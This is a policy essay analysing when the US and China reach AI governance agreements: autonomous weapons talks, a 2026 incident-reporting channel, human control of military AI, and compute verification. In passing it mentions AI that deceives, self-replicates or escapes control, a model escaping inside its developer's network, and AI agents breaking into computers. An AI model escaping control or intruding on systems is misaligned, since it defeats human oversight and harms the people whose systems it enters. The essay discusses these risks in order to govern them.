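In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by senior scientists, officials and executives in the two countries. They found people on both sides worried about AI that rapidly improves itself or escapes human control. In a 2024 standard, TC260, the official committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, told companies to treat with caution any model able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. Ministers in Seoul described nearly the same behaviors in a May 2024 statement, which China did not sign even though it evidently shared the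 technical worry.

The study has limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. They looked only for statements that took extreme risks seriously, so they could not show how common the worry was, and they had no access to private positions. Many of the people they quote are professors, legislators or company heads who cannot commit a government. The American half also went out of date quickly, because by September 2025 the White House was dismissing such risks in the Security Council. A year later, though, the two governments agreed to warn each other about AI incidents.

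### Four conditions

Since worry alone doesn't produce agreement, it makes sense to look at the proposed rule. Four features of a rule might matter.

A rule may limit the forces of the government calling for it, or it may limit only third parties. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep nuclear weapons from other countries because both benefited when few countries had them. At the time, the two had thousands of warheads aimed at each other.

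Agreement also depends on whether countries can check each other's compliance. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) argues that inspectors must see enough to be sure a country is complying, but not so much that they help its enemies plan an attack, and that often no inspection can meet both conditions. AI has the two features that, according to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), together make agreement hardest: its civilian and military uses look alike, and it is used throughout the economy and the military.

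Whether a shared worry leads to an agreement depends partly on whether the leading AI powers would gain from one. For now, those powers are mostly the United States and China, which can make nearly any rule on frontier AI pointless by staying out.

Agreement can depend on whether the text defines the risk the same way for all parties. Every UN member condemns terrorism, but negotiations on a comprehensive convention against it have stalled for more than two decades, largely over who counts as a terrorist.

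The table applies these conditions to six texts or proposals.

| Text | Binds the powers' own forces? | Can others check? | Do the leading AI powers gain? | One definition? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution on terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, 2025 | No | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Passed without a vote |
| American and Chinese resolutions on access, 2024 | No | Nothing to measure | Yes, goodwill at little cost | Hardly needs one | Passed without a vote |
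| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear decisions, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Agreement |
| Assembly resolution on nuclear command, 2025 | Yes | No | Little | Yes | 118–9–44, with the US against |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Yes | Barely | No | Only since September 2026 | No treaty |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | Agreement in outline |

The third condition fits the results best, since every text that the two powers accepted offered them something. This reasoning can become circular, because it is easy to decide after the fact that a government gained from whatever it signed. The two nuclear texts are the most useful check on this, because they contain almost the same commitment. The United States accepted it as an exchange of promises with its main rival but voted against it as a demand from the Assembly, so what a government gains from a commitment depends partly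 on who asks for it.

Having to bind one's own forces is less of an obstacle to agreement than might be expected. Biden and Xi did so in one sentence, which affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, because neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine.

The column on checking explains almost nothing, even though scholars write a lot about checking. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that states mostly keep their agreements because most agreements ask for little more than states would have done anyway. Such agreements don't need inspectors. Checking starts to matter when a rule would make a government give up something it wants, and no AI agreement between the leading powers has yet done so.

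### Autonomous weapons: many speeches, no treaty

Governments condemn autonomous weapons for different reasons. Costa Rica has warned of accidental escalation, Sri Lanka of threats to the laws that protect civilians, and Ukraine, which uses AI in its own defense, of an arms race. These concerns reinforce each other in speeches, but a rule that addresses one may not address another. For example, a system reliable enough to satisfy Sri Lanka could still feed the arms race.

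A country without such weapons also gives up nothing by banning them, and much of the Assembly is in that position. A treaty would limit the armies of the United States, Russia and Israel, and all three voted against the 2025 resolution, which was only a step toward negotiations.

Checking compliance would be very hard. The same drone, with the same camera and processor, can wait for an operator's command or choose its own target, depending on software that its owner can change overnight. Counting drones therefore wouldn't show whether a country was complying. An inspector would have to read the code and the combat records, which an army at war is unlikely to hand over.

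The military gain from cheating is also large. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, but a drone that needs no link keeps flying. An army that gave up this advantage would want assurance that its opponent had too, which nobody could give.

That leaves the definition, which Russia had long cited as the obstacle. It never seems to have been what held the big military powers back, because the experts agreed on a definition in September 2026 and the November conference still did not start negotiating a treaty. However, two months is a short time for governments to change their positions.

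In the same week in November, Washington and Beijing appear to have settled a much smaller part of the issue. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on the 19th, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes his version of the rule, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

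This promise goes further than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But a general who personally ordered an offensive would keep the promise even if he let thousands of drones pick their own targets. Each side can also decide for itself which operations count as "major."

There is also little evidence for the pledge. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, in the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Xi asked for AI to stay under human control, but the account describes no specific mechanism. The declaration China, Russia and the United States issued the same day (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026) promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and does not mention AI. Nine days later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) found that neither side had explained how the pledge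 would work.

### The incident channel: few speeches, quick agreement

Neither the US nor China had made loss of control a theme of its General Debate speeches. Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), while Xi said that people must keep AI under control. A forecast based on how much the speeches emphasized each risk would have ranked this agreement among the least likely.

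Before the speeches, the US and Chinese governments had agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of discussions on AI safety. In July, Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that some former officials approved because the talks would give Washington an insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Someone who fears nothing from AI could support the talks for this reason. Beijing could have the same aim, and if both sides come mainly to listen, neither will learn much.

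The summer's break-ins by AI agents came next, and there may also have been a more alarming incident that spring. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, retells a story that it credits to CNN. According to this account, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation.

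CNN published the story on 18 September, and the commentary suggests that it prompted the agreement, because negotiators met two days later. This account is second-hand, the Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has connected the two events. The timing is also weaker evidence because the agreement to hold talks dates from May. But the story illustrates what a channel could be for. If American troops had boarded the ship, Beijing would have needed to learn quickly that a chatbot's mistake had caused it.

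Economic officials met in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. They discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. On the 21st, TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) reported that Bessent had publicly said the discussions included a warning system. Trump gave his speech the next day. Unlike in the Iran case in 2013, when softer words accompanied secret talks, the harsh words in 2026 accompanied publicly reported talks.

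Trump's speech was not entirely misleading, since it rejected only *global* control. The risks it mentioned gave no basis for predicting the deal. A coder who also recorded the remedy he rejected could have predicted the deal's form, though not its subject.

The two sides could agree on the wording without having to settle much. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, which match almost word for word except for the name of the technology. That difference is harmless as long as both names mean the same thing, but neither text defines an incident. According to Huxiu, the main unresolved disagreement was over who decides whether a threat to national security is serious, and whether one side alone may set the threshold for a warning. China insisted on reciprocity.

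The agreement went through quickly partly because the negotiators left some issues out. Huxiu reports that Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, said chip export controls were not on the agenda. Earlier that month, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of *distillation*, training their models on the output of American ones, but China still came to the talks.

The channel that the two governments announced in September was mostly an intention. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts thought that working groups could stop problems from escalating. In October, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) described AI cooperation as only a possible result of the next meeting. In November, Bessent still spoke of building the channel as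 a hope, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). The weapons talks in Geneva have at least produced a shared definition, so they look less like a failure when compared with a channel that may not yet exist.

Older crisis agreements suggest when such a channel would work. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent incidents at sea, and their navies met every year afterward to discuss violations. Both sides witnessed any near-collision, so neither could deny it had happened. The situation is similar when one country's AI agent breaks into the other's computers, because the victim already has evidence and mainly wants an explanation. But when a model escapes inside its developer's own network, only one side knows, and that government can keep quiet.

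Beijing has also turned down crisis calls before, including one from the American defense secretary in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

### What rivals can safely work on

Cooperating with a rival on AI safety may advance dangerous capabilities, leak sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) considers these risks and concludes that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. With protocols, for example, two countries can agree on how to run a test for deception without showing each other a model or the results.

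The agenda Bessent described in November, which includes exchanges on testing models, fits this well. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would burden both sides more, since a duty to test can delay a product. But each government could enforce the duty at home, so the two could start without inspectors and find out later whether they needed them.

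If governments did need to verify an AI agreement, the tools for doing so are unfinished. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) examines how to check compliance with rules on AI development and deployment that involve thousands of advanced chips. It identifies six largely independent methods. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programs. A cheater would have to defeat several at once. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance this way, but many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested under attack.

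Chip-based monitoring may fail for political reasons before engineers finish developing it. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia, the American chip maker, over suspected back doors in its products. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it wanted to build its own. A monitoring feature in American chips cannot monitor data centers that don't use those chips. Methods that rely on people avoid this problem, but a whistleblower in an authoritarian country takes a much greater risk than one in a democracy.

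The scheme would also miss much of what governments worry about, because it covers only large-scale computing. A drone's targeting software runs on a small processor, and a criminal can run a downloaded model on rented machines.

### The six risks, judged by the conditions

**Misuse** is most likely to lead to an agreement when the culprits are terrorists or criminals. A rule against them binds third parties and benefits every government, and older treaties supply most of the definitions. An agreement is unlikely when the culprits are states. In the interview where he praised the military pledge, Bessent also called Chinese models that attackers were using "dangerous" and said America's technological lead was the best defense.

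Agreement on warnings and common test methods for loss of control looks achievable, and the two leading powers have begun to discuss both. Limits on how fast companies build more capable systems look unachievable as long as either government thinks they would make it fall behind. An accident that frightened both governments could change that, so an agreed way to report accidents may matter more than its modest wording suggests.

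On military escalation, rival powers will promise to keep humans in control of the most serious decisions, especially nuclear ones, if the other side promises the same, but they will not yet accept limits on weapons they expect to use.

Governments are unlikely to reach an agreement on **disinformation** because they define it differently. Wasil and Durgin note that the Chinese standard counts content inciting "the subversion of state power" among the security risks of AI, and a democracy could hardly sign a treaty against that. Governments could more easily agree on technical labels for AI-generated images and video, because labeling doesn't require anyone to decide whether the content is true.

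No great obstacle prevents an agreement on labor disruption, but governments have less need for one because a country can retrain its workers without waiting for others to do the same. That could change if governments came to believe that protecting jobs at home would lose business to rivals abroad.

Governments readily agree on aims for reducing unequal access to AI. Agreements to provide money, training and translated data could follow, since the leading powers gain friends by doing so. Agreeing to share advanced chips is much harder, because the United States sees its control over them as a source of security.

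### Trading access for safety

A government that gains nothing from a safety rule might still accept it in exchange for something else. The obvious trade is to offer developing countries access to AI and training in return for their support on safety. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a version in which the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems from spreading.

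Two earlier treaties offer some support for this. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries that renounced nuclear weapons received a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and nearly every state joined. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, until its members created a fund in 1990 to help poorer countries replace the banned chemicals. Both joined within about two years. The fund covered a specific cost, that of switching chemicals, so each side could see what it was getting. Restrictions on trade with non-members also helped.

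The US-sponsored UN resolution of March 2024 and the Seoul ministers' statement both called for AI safety and wider access to AI, and both won support from developing countries. But neither involved a payment, so neither shows that anyone traded one for the other.

There are three reasons to doubt that the bargain would work. First, most developing countries have no frontier developers to regulate, so their support would add votes and legitimacy without changing what is built in California or Beijing. They do have things to offer, such as minerals and sites for data centers, and an agreement would be worth more if it kept reckless companies from moving to a country without rules. Second, they can get help without giving anything in return. When the United States and China described their rival offers of technology and training to the Security Council in 2025, neither made safety commitments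 a condition. Third, they have reason to distrust promises. Rich countries pledged 100 billion dollars a year in climate finance by 2020 and delivered it two years late. Zambia's abstention in November 2026, over money to attend the next Global Dialogue, suggests that even small sums are hard to get.

Any such trade would also need a forum. The Center on International Cooperation sees AI governance moving at three scales at once: like-minded coalitions, the narrow deal between Washington and Beijing, and the UN's universal bodies, where the other efforts might eventually come together. At present, the countries that want access and those that could accept safety rules mostly meet in separate forums.

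The natural trade between the United States and China would be chips for safety commitments, but both have avoided it. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad, and Bessent insisted that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition". Keeping the subjects separate protects an agreement from the dispute over chips, and without that separation the two countries might never have agreed on the incident channel. But analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations. China has also linked unrelated subjects before, suspending nuclear arms-control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan.
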